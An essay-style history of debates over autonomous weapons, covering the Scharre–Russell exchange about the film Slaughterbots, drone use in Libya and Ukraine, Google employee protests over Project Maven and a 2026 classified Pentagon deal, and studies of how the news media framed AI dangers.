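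The argument is older than the film. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* made it from within the campaign in 2015. World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) described scalability as the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons, more important than any superiority over human soldiers. It also predicted that the public would understand only after seeing footage of robots killing unarmed civilians, when it might be too late, and *Slaughterbots* later presented a fictional version of that footage ahead of any real footage.

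The film, like the campaign's founding documents, is about obedient machines. Breaking Defense told its readers to fear "robots that obey the wrong human" rather than robots that rebel. Nothing in the film malfunctions, and no machine has aims of its own, so a viewer would have learned nothing from it about misalignment.

The new argument was also easier to test than old ones such as the view that a machine should never decide to kill a person, which production figures can't refute. It forecast cheap massacres, and whether they happen depends on who builds the drones, who gets hold of them and whether anyone can stop them.

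### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre disputed the forecast on each of these points. A former US Army Ranger, he had led the working group behind the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and by 2017 he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he said the film "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument.

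Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, together with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of FLI. The two sides largely agreed about what engineers could build. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that they disagreed as much about politics and how institutions behave as about the science.

According to Scharre, the film rests on four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

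- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He considered these questionable at best and at worst "completely fanciful".

Scharre was most scornful of the film's treatment of defences. He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Some of the film's drones blast through walls to let others in, but he thought several layers of protection would deal with those. He later told Breaking Defense that people would have more reason to invest in countermeasures as the threat grew.

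According to Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Russell and his co-authors replied that defending against drones is not easy. Russell had already told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure, although the Pentagon had been looking for one for more than a decade. The navy had a laser, but it worked on one fairly large drone at a time. Friendly drones might intercept hostile ones, but they would have to be waiting nearly everywhere an attack might come.

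They were partly discussing different situations. An army that expects drones can protect a base with nets, jammers and guns. But chicken wire over a window doesn't protect someone who has to walk to work, and no country could shield every street before a first surprise attack. After that attack, defenders would adapt, so the same method might not work again on the same scale. Scharre's objection is therefore a good answer to the film's claim that nothing can stop the drones, but a weaker answer to the fear of a single devastating surprise attack.

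Scharre doubted that governments would want huge numbers of tiny drones for killing civilians. The reply was that they might have reasons to build large drone forces. This is more plausible if the drones are first built for war. Many governments might order a million drones to fight an enemy army, even though few would do so to massacre a city, and a later ruler could use those drones against civilians.

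Scharre conceded that nobody could keep the basic technology from terrorists, since anyone can buy a hobby drone, but he doubted that they could obtain good weapons in bulk or coordinate a large attack. Russell partly agreed. He told Crowder that people with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, and would need autonomy only for tens of thousands. But he feared that once factories were making such weapons legally, terrorists could get them as easily as assault rifles.

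The attackers in *Slaughterbots* already have a large stock of finished weapons rather than a few improvised drones, and the film does not explain how they got them. In his last contribution to the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to an attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted that armed groups would carry out more such attacks, at larger scales and with greater autonomy, but did not expect any to be large enough to count as mass destruction.

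Russell modeled his proposed treaty on the ban on chemical weapons. He argued that chemical weapons are easy to make, but the ban keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies have to check who their customers are and report big orders. He wanted the same for drones, and by 2019 he was also proposing inspections to catch secret mass production.

Scharre objected that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons, and might not even cover the weapons in the film, because they discriminate so well between targets. The Pentagon's definitions give some support to the second objection. Under them, a drone that hunts one named senator could arguably count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, while a drone that hunts anyone wearing a certain uniform would be autonomous. A treaty that copied those definitions could allow the first drone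 and ban the second.

Russell and his co-authors replied that the historical record contradicts the claim that bans do not work. But Scharre told FLI's podcast in July 2018 that history has enough successes and failures to support either side, and that successful bans tend to have a clear rule that everyone understands. He mentioned the treaty on cluster munitions, which simply bans them. "Meaningful human control" is a much vaguer standard. Russell put the chance of a ban within a decade at less than 50%, and by late 2026 the governments in Geneva had agreed only to start drafting.

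### Libya and the difficulty of proving autonomy

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones had hunted down retreating forces in Libya the year before. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Journalists soon wrote that an autonomous weapon might have killed people for the first time.

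The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do and listed it alongside other drones in the same operations. It did not show that the weapon had chosen its own target in any particular attack, or attribute any death to it. The report is good evidence that such a weapon was present on a battlefield, but only weak evidence that it killed anyone without a human choosing the target.

Scharre described the same difficulty in the 2018 podcast. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself, though as far as he knew no one had used it that way in combat. A later version, the Harop, appeared to have hit a bus full of fighters in the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. A person had probably directed that attack, since a bus emits no radar signal. Scharre asked the manufacturer for details but did not get much of an answer.

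Wreckage and video rarely show whether a person or the weapon selected the target, and the people who know have reasons to mislead. A manufacturer may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and then keep the details from the buyers' enemies, while an army may prefer to say its soldiers made the decision. Reports may therefore overstate or understate a weapon's autonomy, and some autonomous attacks may have gone unreported.

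Differing definitions add to the confusion. Scharre said in the podcast that, with few exceptions, weapons able to search a wide area and attack without approval did not yet exist. Russell (2022) wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "exist now" and that fighters were already using them in some conflicts. Russell's statement is plainly true by the broad definition, but that does not mean anyone had built the drones in his film.

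He had gone further in 2019, when he told Breaking Defense that the Swiss authorities had made some assassin drones "to see if they would work", and that they did. In the Swiss test he was referring to, from April 2018, engineers set off a small explosive charge against a model head and concluded that a person would be unlikely to survive. The test did not show whether a drone could find the right victim by itself.

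### What has come true since Ukraine

The war in Ukraine proved Russell right that small lethal drones could be made cheaply and in large numbers. Small attack drones there cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars each, and Ukraine's defence ministry contracted for 1.8 million drones of all types for 2024 and 2025, according to press reports collected in *Drones* (2024). Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects the production of cheap, precise weapons to accelerate. Governments now mass-produce small lethal drones, but chiefly for fighting other armies, not as the weapons of mass destruction that Scharre doubted they would build.

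These numbers also make Russell's treaty harder to enforce. In 2017, an inspector who found a factory making a million small armed drones would have had good reason to be suspicious. Now such a factory may be making piloted drones for an ordinary war, so the inspector can judge only by the software, which is easily changed.

Most of the drones still have pilots. *Drones* reports that in late 2024 Lorenz Meier of Auterion, which sells guidance software, estimated that fewer than a tenth were AI-guided. Even in those, a person often picks the target and the software completes the attack. The Pentagon would call such a drone semi-autonomous.

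Armies want the software mainly because jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. A Ukrainian official said that most units hit their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and that new pilots could hit as few as 10 per cent. The press put the rate for AI-guided drones above 80 per cent. These figures come from people at war and companies with products to sell, and they may not compare similar missions. Even so, the incentive is clear, and it complicates Scharre's argument that jamming was one of the defences that made the film unrealistic. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed armies towards the autonomy that Russell feared.

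Some products supposedly do more than finish an attack. The developers of one Ukrainian system said it recognises infantry as well as vehicles, follows several targets at once and can prioritise one of them. As in Libya, this describes a capability and does not show how often soldiers let the machine choose the target.

In July 2026 human pilots were still essential. Choussat (2026) explains that software cannot yet reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, or cope with decoys and prepared defences. Human Rights Watch had argued something close to this about distinction, but now the armies' own soldiers are also among those at risk. This limitation does not protect against people who do not care whom they kill, and Choussat points out that drones for indiscriminate mass killing are easier to design than drones for precise battlefield attacks. Russell made a similar point in 2017, saying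 that a slaughterbot would be good enough even if it worked only half the time.

Piloted drones have killed on a scale that Russell had associated with autonomy. They account for most of the casualties in Ukraine, 80 per cent according to Choussat's article, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. Russell was right that nobody could hand-fly tens of thousands of drones in a single strike, but a country that trains enough pilots can fly millions over several years. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore have prevented little of this killing.

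According to Choussat, jammers, guns, missiles, nets and other drones stop most drones before they reach a target. But the defender often pays more than the attacker, and the United States has spent millions of dollars shooting down drones that cost tens of thousands. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* cites an estimate that the US defence budget for 2026 might include about $7.5 billion for stopping drones.

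In June 2025 Ukraine damaged Russian air bases in a surprise attack with cheap drones. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* quotes a comment that fences and guard posts no longer secure an air base. The attack supports Russell's argument that defenders cannot be ready everywhere, although the attacker was a government and the targets were military. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes drone warfare as a cycle in which each side responds to the other's latest innovation. If so, neither the film's claim that nothing can stop the drones nor Scharre's confidence in countermeasures would hold for long.

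Armed groups have obtained drones, as both sides predicted. The Cipher Brief reports that 65 non-state groups have sophisticated drone weapons and that 113 countries have military drones, up from 58 countries a decade earlier. Nobody has publicly documented a terrorist group using thousands of autonomous drones to hunt civilians.

One reason may be that simpler methods work. Readers who discussed *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* pointed out that an attacker can kill a crowd by driving a truck into it. Others answered that a truck cannot easily cross a guarded border, and that a group such as Hezbollah, which already receives drones from Iran, might well want a swarm. Events so far support Scharre's view on terrorism, but they cover only a few years, and the weapons have improved quickly in that time.

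Swarms that coordinate without human direction were also not yet in use when The Cipher Brief surveyed the subject, but it reported that nearly every advanced military was planning for them and that they might reach the battlefield within months or years. Three years after the film, a critic commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody seemed to be publicly developing tiny drones that recognise a person's face and kill them. The critic took this as a sign that such drones were neither so easy to make nor so useful. Secrecy could also explain the lack of public development, since a government would be unlikely to advertise an assassination weapon.

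The film shows autonomous killing arriving suddenly, with a product launch and a massacre. Scharre described a slower process to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in October 2025. He said militaries are automating how they find and process targets one task at a time, much as carmakers have moved towards self-driving cars. An army could reach full autonomy this way without an attack that investigators could later identify as the first fully autonomous one.

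## The Google employees' protest against Project Maven

American drones were recording more video than the Pentagon's analysts could watch, so in 2017 the Pentagon turned to machine learning. On 26 April, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team by memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to build software for the campaign against Islamic State that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert an analyst. Work wanted results in 90-day sprints, after which the team would take on other kinds of intelligence.

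Google joined the project that September. Most of its employees learned of this only in late February 2018, and by June the company had announced that it would leave.

### Software that labelled drone video

Maven's staff and a data-labelling company first labelled objects in stored footage by hand. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then used those labels to find similar objects in new video. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said it would start with 38 classes of objects. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He also said AI would not be selecting targets any time soon.

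Maven was not an autonomous weapon, since people still checked the labels, chose the targets and fired the missiles. When Work announced the project, Breaking Defense (2017) reassured its readers, "This is not SkyNet".

The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported the Pentagon's statement that analysts had used Maven for drone strikes against Islamic State little more than six months after the project began. A wrong label from the software could mislead an analyst and, in turn, the officer who ordered a strike. The software could therefore contribute to a death without choosing anyone to kill, and much of the later argument was about how much responsibility its developers bore.

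### From the contract to the withdrawal

Google obtained its 18-month contract through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, which kept Google's name out of public view. Executives played it down as a $9 million deal, but The Intercept reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, was also pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions.

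In late February 2018, word of the project spread on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron (2018) made the project public on 6 March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. The employees' letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, appeared in the *New York Times* on 4 April with about 3,000 signatures, and the count later passed 4,000.

In mid-May, about a dozen employees, a tiny part of Google's workforce, resigned partly over Maven. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over one of its business decisions. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare. Others complained that executives had become secretive and stopped listening, and some also mentioned Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its trouble with diversity.

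That same week, ICRAC, the scientists' group that helped start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a supporting letter from academics. More than 90 signed on the first day, and 1,179 had signed by 25 June. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Noam Chomsky and Toby Walsh, who had organised two of the earlier appeals against autonomous weapons.

Greene told her staff on Friday 1 June that the contract would lapse in March 2019. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later the company published its AI Principles.

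The employees had asked Google to cancel the project immediately and to promise that neither the company nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Google met neither demand in full. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that Google honours its contracts and would finish this one. In its AI principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

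The promise may not have covered Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling video is to save analysts' time, though a critic could have answered that labels used to plan a strike directly facilitate injury. But the principles restrained the company for a while. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them.

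### Why the employees objected

Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces the employees' letter, which begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Greene had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of uses, and that the military could easily use the software for such tasks after receiving it. They also refused to "outsource the moral responsibility" for their technology to third parties, and called it unacceptable to help the US government with surveillance that might have lethal results.

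The rest of the letter was about Google itself. Billions of people trusted the company with their data, and the employees thought it was already struggling to keep that trust "amid growing fears of biased and weaponized AI". They warned that Maven would damage the brand beyond repair and make it harder to recruit talented people. They also said it would place Google among military contractors such as Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics.

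The letter does not mention misalignment or, more surprisingly, autonomous weapons. The employees assumed that the software would do what the Pentagon wanted, and they objected to it for that reason. Their proposed ban on "warfare technology" would have covered a targeting aid under full human control as well as a self-directed drone.

Some at Google had argued that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. If so, Google's withdrawal might not have saved anyone from a drone strike. The protesting employees answered that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into users' lives set it apart. This is a good reply for someone who wants to avoid contributing to drone strikes, but a weak one for someone who mainly wants fewer people to die in them. The protest could therefore succeed in getting Google to withdraw even if Maven continued without it.

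### The case for Maven

Google's spokespeople said the software only flagged images for human review, was for "non-offensive uses only", and would save lives and spare people tedious work. Another defence, reported by Gizmodo, was that Google was merely supplying open-source software, which the military could have used anyway. Greene held debates with speakers for and against the project, and later conceded that the company could not control everything customers did with its technology.

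The claim about non-offensive uses is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's account of analysts using Maven for strikes, although that account does not show whether Google's part of the software was involved. The open-source defence was also incomplete. According to the academics' letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, Google was providing engineering expertise as well, and a company would be unlikely to expect $250 million a year for software that anyone could download.

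Pentagon officials thought they needed commercial companies because the best computer vision was outside government. Cukor said that the United States was in "an AI arms race" and that the military could put together a working system only with commercial partners. An assessment of the project's first months, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, praised Maven's "frankly incredible success" and noted that the team had started with only six members.

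Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon by the time Google withdrew, publicly criticised the decision. He said the employees had considered the lives the software might help take but not the American and allied lives it might save. He also objected that Google was running an AI research centre in China while declining to help its own country's armed forces. Google could have answered this charge of inconsistency by closing the centre, but the point about saving lives is more serious. Better labels could prevent a mistaken strike, but faster analysis could also lead to more strikes, and outsiders could not see the records that would show which effect was larger.

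### How the protest joined the "killer robots" story

The academics, unlike the employees, connected Project Maven to autonomous weapons. In their letter, they predicted that commanders would be tempted to reduce or drop human review once they came to see the software as reliable. They cited a report that the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. From there, they wrote, it was "just a short step" to drones that kill without human supervision. They asked Google to support a treaty and to pledge never to take part in the "development, manufacture, trade or use" of autonomous weapons. FLI's pledge of July 2018, which Google DeepMind signed, contained almost the same words.

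The academics also feared that Google might combine its users' personal data with military surveillance, and that Maven would support "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked people because of patterns in their behaviour rather than anything they were known to have done. Humans were already ordering those strikes. Like the employees, the academics did not discuss machines with aims of their own.

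Several publications then presented the protest as part of the campaign against autonomous weapons:

- Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, described Google's decision for the Arms Control Association as "the latest chapter" in the debate about weapons "sometimes called 'killer robots'". The article added that Google's work could help set the stage for fully autonomous drone strikes.
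- The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) introduced ICRAC to its readers as a group co-founded by researchers worried about autonomous weapons.
- Global News put a link in the middle of its article to a story about scientists threatening to boycott a South Korean university over "AI weapons".
- Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* set the academics' letter beside that boycott and the latest UN talks on a ban.

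The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots encouraged the association between Project Maven and killer robots. Castelino reports that Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, welcomed Google's pledge, and that the campaign pressed the company to endorse a treaty and to invite Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to do the same.

These examples show how the link arose, but not how common it was. The Arms Control Association and FLI both worked on weapons and had reason to see Maven as part of their subject. The Intercept's first report and Gizmodo's report on the resignations discussed drones, targeting and Google's culture without mentioning autonomous weapons. Someone who read only those two reports would have learned that a technology company was helping with drone strikes, while people who heard the story from the campaigners could easily have concluded that Google had been building killer robots and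 had stopped.

### Maven after Google, and Google after its pledge

Maven grew after Google left. Palantir, which the employees had listed first among the firms they did not want Google to resemble, became Maven's leading contractor. In May 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources for commanders, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. The encyclopaedia article *Project Maven* puts the project's initial funding at $70 million and reports that the Pentagon credits Maven with helping to target American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024.

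The employees were therefore right that software for labelling video would become more closely involved in attacks. The academics' "short step" has taken longer, as in early 2026, eight years after they wrote, Maven reportedly still did not fire on targets it had selected itself. Their argument that commanders would come to rely on the software could still prove correct if human approval becomes a formality.

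Google removed its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, along with its promise not to build surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post that Fortune (2025) quotes. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

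In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). The 2018 version named things the company would refuse to build, but the 2025 version mostly describes procedures, which do not in themselves rule out weapons. One stated aim of these procedures is to keep the technology in line with "user goals", which would do little to reassure the 2018 protesters if the user were an army.

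No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers, described the old restrictions as specific concessions by executives to the protest against Maven. The timing in 2018 supports this. But Greene wrote that Google had seen the need for a set of principles when it first considered the contract, so the protest may have strengthened a policy that Google would have written anyway.

### The 2026 agreement

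By April 2026 Google was negotiating to put Gemini, its main family of AI models, on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The organisers drew directly on the 2018 protest, but asked for less. Google already supplied the Pentagon with AI for unclassified work, and one organiser wanted the company to reject classified work "entirely for now".

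Their main argument was that nobody at Google could check how the military used a model on a secret network. "Human lives are already being lost and civil liberties put at risk," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’*. They worried about the profiling of individuals and the targeting of innocent civilians. They also wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The warning about mistakes comes closer to describing misalignment than anything in the 2018 letter, though it could also refer to ordinary errors.

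Google confirmed the deal the next day. The Next Web reported that it allowed use for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported that experts said the Pentagon had no enforceable duty to respect the limits.

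Like Maven, Gemini is not an autonomous weapon. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such models were too large and slow to run inside a drone. He worried about the precedent, because the Pentagon might expect the same loose terms for later, more capable systems.

Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a spokesperson repeated the company's view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In February, however, Google had quietly left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The company was evidently more willing to sell a general model than to build a particular weapon, but on a classified network it would have trouble finding out whether a customer had used the model to build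 a weapon.

About 1,000 employees had signed the letter by early May, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. Some resigned. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported a director's departure in June. Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on alignment, left on 9 June.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recounts months of lobbying inside the company. He wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight mechanisms and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. He never got an answer. He also pressed Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed FLI's pledge in 2018, to threaten to leave. Because the deal contained no binding limits, Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat.

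*Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a longer version of Turner's account, describes how he asked Stuart Russell, the researcher behind *Slaughterbots*, for a public statement while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept unrestricted terms. Turner writes that Russell agreed on stage at a conference, but no statement followed. Dean left Google that August, and Turner adds that no public information connects the departure with the deal. These are one participant's recollections, and the people he criticises may remember the events differently.

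Two more researchers left Google DeepMind in October. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with the "wave" of AI researchers who had quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. The other, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate both for military work and for developing "artificial superintelligence safely in the future" (interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

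In 2018 the letters from employees and academics treated military AI as a matter of war, privacy and corporate conduct. By 2026 some protesters worked on the safety of advanced AI, and Kirsch saw the same weakness in Google's governance behind the dangers of both military and advanced AI. Turner specialised in AI safety but left over mass surveillance and "killer robots", a campaigners' phrase that he used freely. Neither man's account shows that concern about weapons led him to worry about misalignment, or vice versa.

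### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's product | Object recognition for drone video | General-purpose AI models on classified networks |
| Signatures | About 3,000 at publication, over 4,000 later | About 600 at publication, about 1,000 a week later |
| Reported resignations | About a dozen by mid-May | At least four by late October |
| Stage of the deal | About six months into an 18-month contract | Final negotiations |
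| Other suppliers | Microsoft and Amazon, according to the employees' letter | Seven other companies with agreements for classified networks |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse and issued a weapons pledge | Google signed and kept the agreement |

Fewer people signed in 2026, although Google had grown much larger, perhaps partly because many employees did not know about the deal. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Word of Maven had spread on such a list in 2018. Google DeepMind staff also told the BBC that their contracts forbade them to criticise the company publicly. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force a U-turn on gagging former staff, but that came six months after the deal.

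Threatening to resign had also become less effective. Laura Nolan pointed to layoffs and to executives' hopes that AI could replace engineers. A Google DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who left. Before the deal, Turner had reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but might listen to a few stars it could not easily replace. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Dean within a day or two. Dean then supported Anthropic, a rival AI company, in its court case against the Pentagon, but Google still signed its own deal.

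Google also had more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. If Google had refused, the Pentagon could have bought from the others, but rival suppliers had existed in 2018 too, so they alone cannot explain the difference. The penalty for refusing was new, as the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing similar terms.

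The earlier protesters' request was also easier to grant than it appeared. Google could satisfy most of them by letting a small contract expire, without breaking any agreement. In 2026, the employees wanted the company to abandon a deal it was about to sign, in a business it had spent years rebuilding.

The 2018 and 2026 protests differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference made one succeed and the other fail. The 2018 case shows that employees can push a large company out of a military project, at least when the company loses little by leaving. But Maven went on to support more strikes without Google, so the case does not show that employees can stop the project itself. In 2026, a protest of about 1,000 people failed under much harder conditions, in which 4,000 might have failed too.

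Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years, and the company could withdraw it without outside approval. Turner concluded that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to hold firm inside companies, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. His experience is only one case, but the pledge's withdrawal supports him on this point, because the employees who won the pledge had no way to enforce it.

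## What analyses of news coverage found

Weapons were one of the main dangers that journalists linked to AI, but in most counts other dangers received more coverage. No study ranks weapons directly against jobs, bias, privacy and loss of control in a representative sample of the press. The evidence comes from studies of other questions, which used different newspapers, years and categories.

Most news about AI covered topics other than danger. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, read 399 articles published in five American papers between 2009 and September 2018. Business was the most common main topic, and slightly more articles mentioned a benefit of AI than a risk. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) reviewed earlier research and concluded that ethics was a niche topic in AI news.

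### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The longest record comes from Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in all, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". This left just over 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid online workers read each one, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed. The workers could choose from seven concerns:

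- People lose control of powerful AI.
- AI takes people's jobs.
- Military uses of AI kill people or lead to wars.
- AI lacks ethical reasoning.
- The field progresses too slowly.
- A "singularity", a sudden leap in machine intelligence, harms humanity.
- Humans merge with machines in a harmful way.

The military concern was broader than autonomous weapons, since its examples were "robotic soldiers" and "killer drones". The list did not include privacy or bias, so the study cannot be used to rank weapons against them.

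Fast and Horvitz dropped paragraphs that the workers found irrelevant, then counted an article as expressing a concern if even one worker had ticked that concern for one paragraph. When they had tested this rule on the military concern, about a fifth of the paragraphs were false alarms. Requiring two workers instead of one removed the false alarms but missed 41% of the genuine cases. They accepted the false alarms because many concerns were rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in 30 years.

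Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Among the concerns, fear of losing control rose most strikingly, to more than three times its 1980s share of AI articles. Worries about ethics and jobs also grew. Fast and Horvitz did not name military uses among the concerns that had clearly risen, although AI had long been associated with weapons. "Space weapons" was one of the keywords most typical of AI articles in the late 1980s, as was "drones" in the early 2000s.

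The categories could overlap. One of the paper's examples of loss of control is a 2009 article about computer systems whose work ranged "from waging war to chatting with customers", and a worker could reasonably have ticked the military box as well.

The data include the campaign's first three years and the 2015 open letter, but end before *Slaughterbots* and the Google protest. They show that fear of losing control of AI was already growing in one influential newspaper's coverage before either event.

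### Counts that include the film and the protest

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) came closest to measuring coverage of autonomous weapons. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and looked in these for four "frames", or ways of presenting the subject: a competition, an economic gold rush, a world without work, and killer robots.

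The killer robots frame reached its largest share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame and more common than the job losses frame. Its share rose slightly in 2017, and Imbrie and colleagues thought *Slaughterbots* might explain the rise. By 2020 it was the least common of the four frames, at 0.2% of AI articles, and they suggested that early concerns about military AI had become less salient.

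That decline partly reflects the growth of AI news. The reported percentages imply that 2020 alone supplied more than two-fifths of the AI articles in the nine-year sample. Articles used the killer robots frame 96 times that year, well above the average of 53, but AI coverage as a whole had grown much faster. Three press-release services also supplied about 43% of the AI articles, and a company announcing a new product has little reason to mention killer robots.

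A more serious problem with the 2015 peak is that the search terms for killer robots included "autonomous weapons" and "slaughterbots", but also "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and any mention of a "ban" close to a mention of AI. An article about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could therefore count as a killer robots article. Because news about existential risk was also plentiful in 2015, the peak may partly reflect worry about misalignment. Elon Musk was named most often in these articles, but this doesn't help separate the two subjects because he had warned about both.

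The search also missed some articles that should have had a frame. The researchers found six when they checked 250 articles, apparently from those without one. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but at that rate the search would have missed nearly as many articles as the 3,207 it found.

Crépel and Cardon (2022), in *Robots vs algorithmes*, come closest to ranking the dangers directly. They gathered 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms, published from 2015 to 2019 by 47 American and British news sources. Using 2,000 hand-labelled headlines, they trained a program to recognise criticism. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, while "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. The program picked out 2,091 critical articles, about 7% of the total. A second program sorted each of these into one of 23 topics based on its vocabulary.

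| Topic | Share of critical articles |
|---|---|
| Web algorithms, such as Facebook's news feed | 22% |
| The future of AI, including machines that surpass or destroy humanity | 18% |
| Job automation | 14% |
| Killer robots | 11% |
| Facial recognition | 10% |

Bias and privacy have no rows of their own because they appeared in several topics, including web algorithms, facial recognition and software for predicting crime. The topics about algorithms, where these worries were concentrated, made up 47% of the critical articles, so bias and privacy together may have received considerably more coverage than weapons. The "future of AI" topic is the closest to misalignment, but it also includes articles about people becoming useless once machines outperform them.

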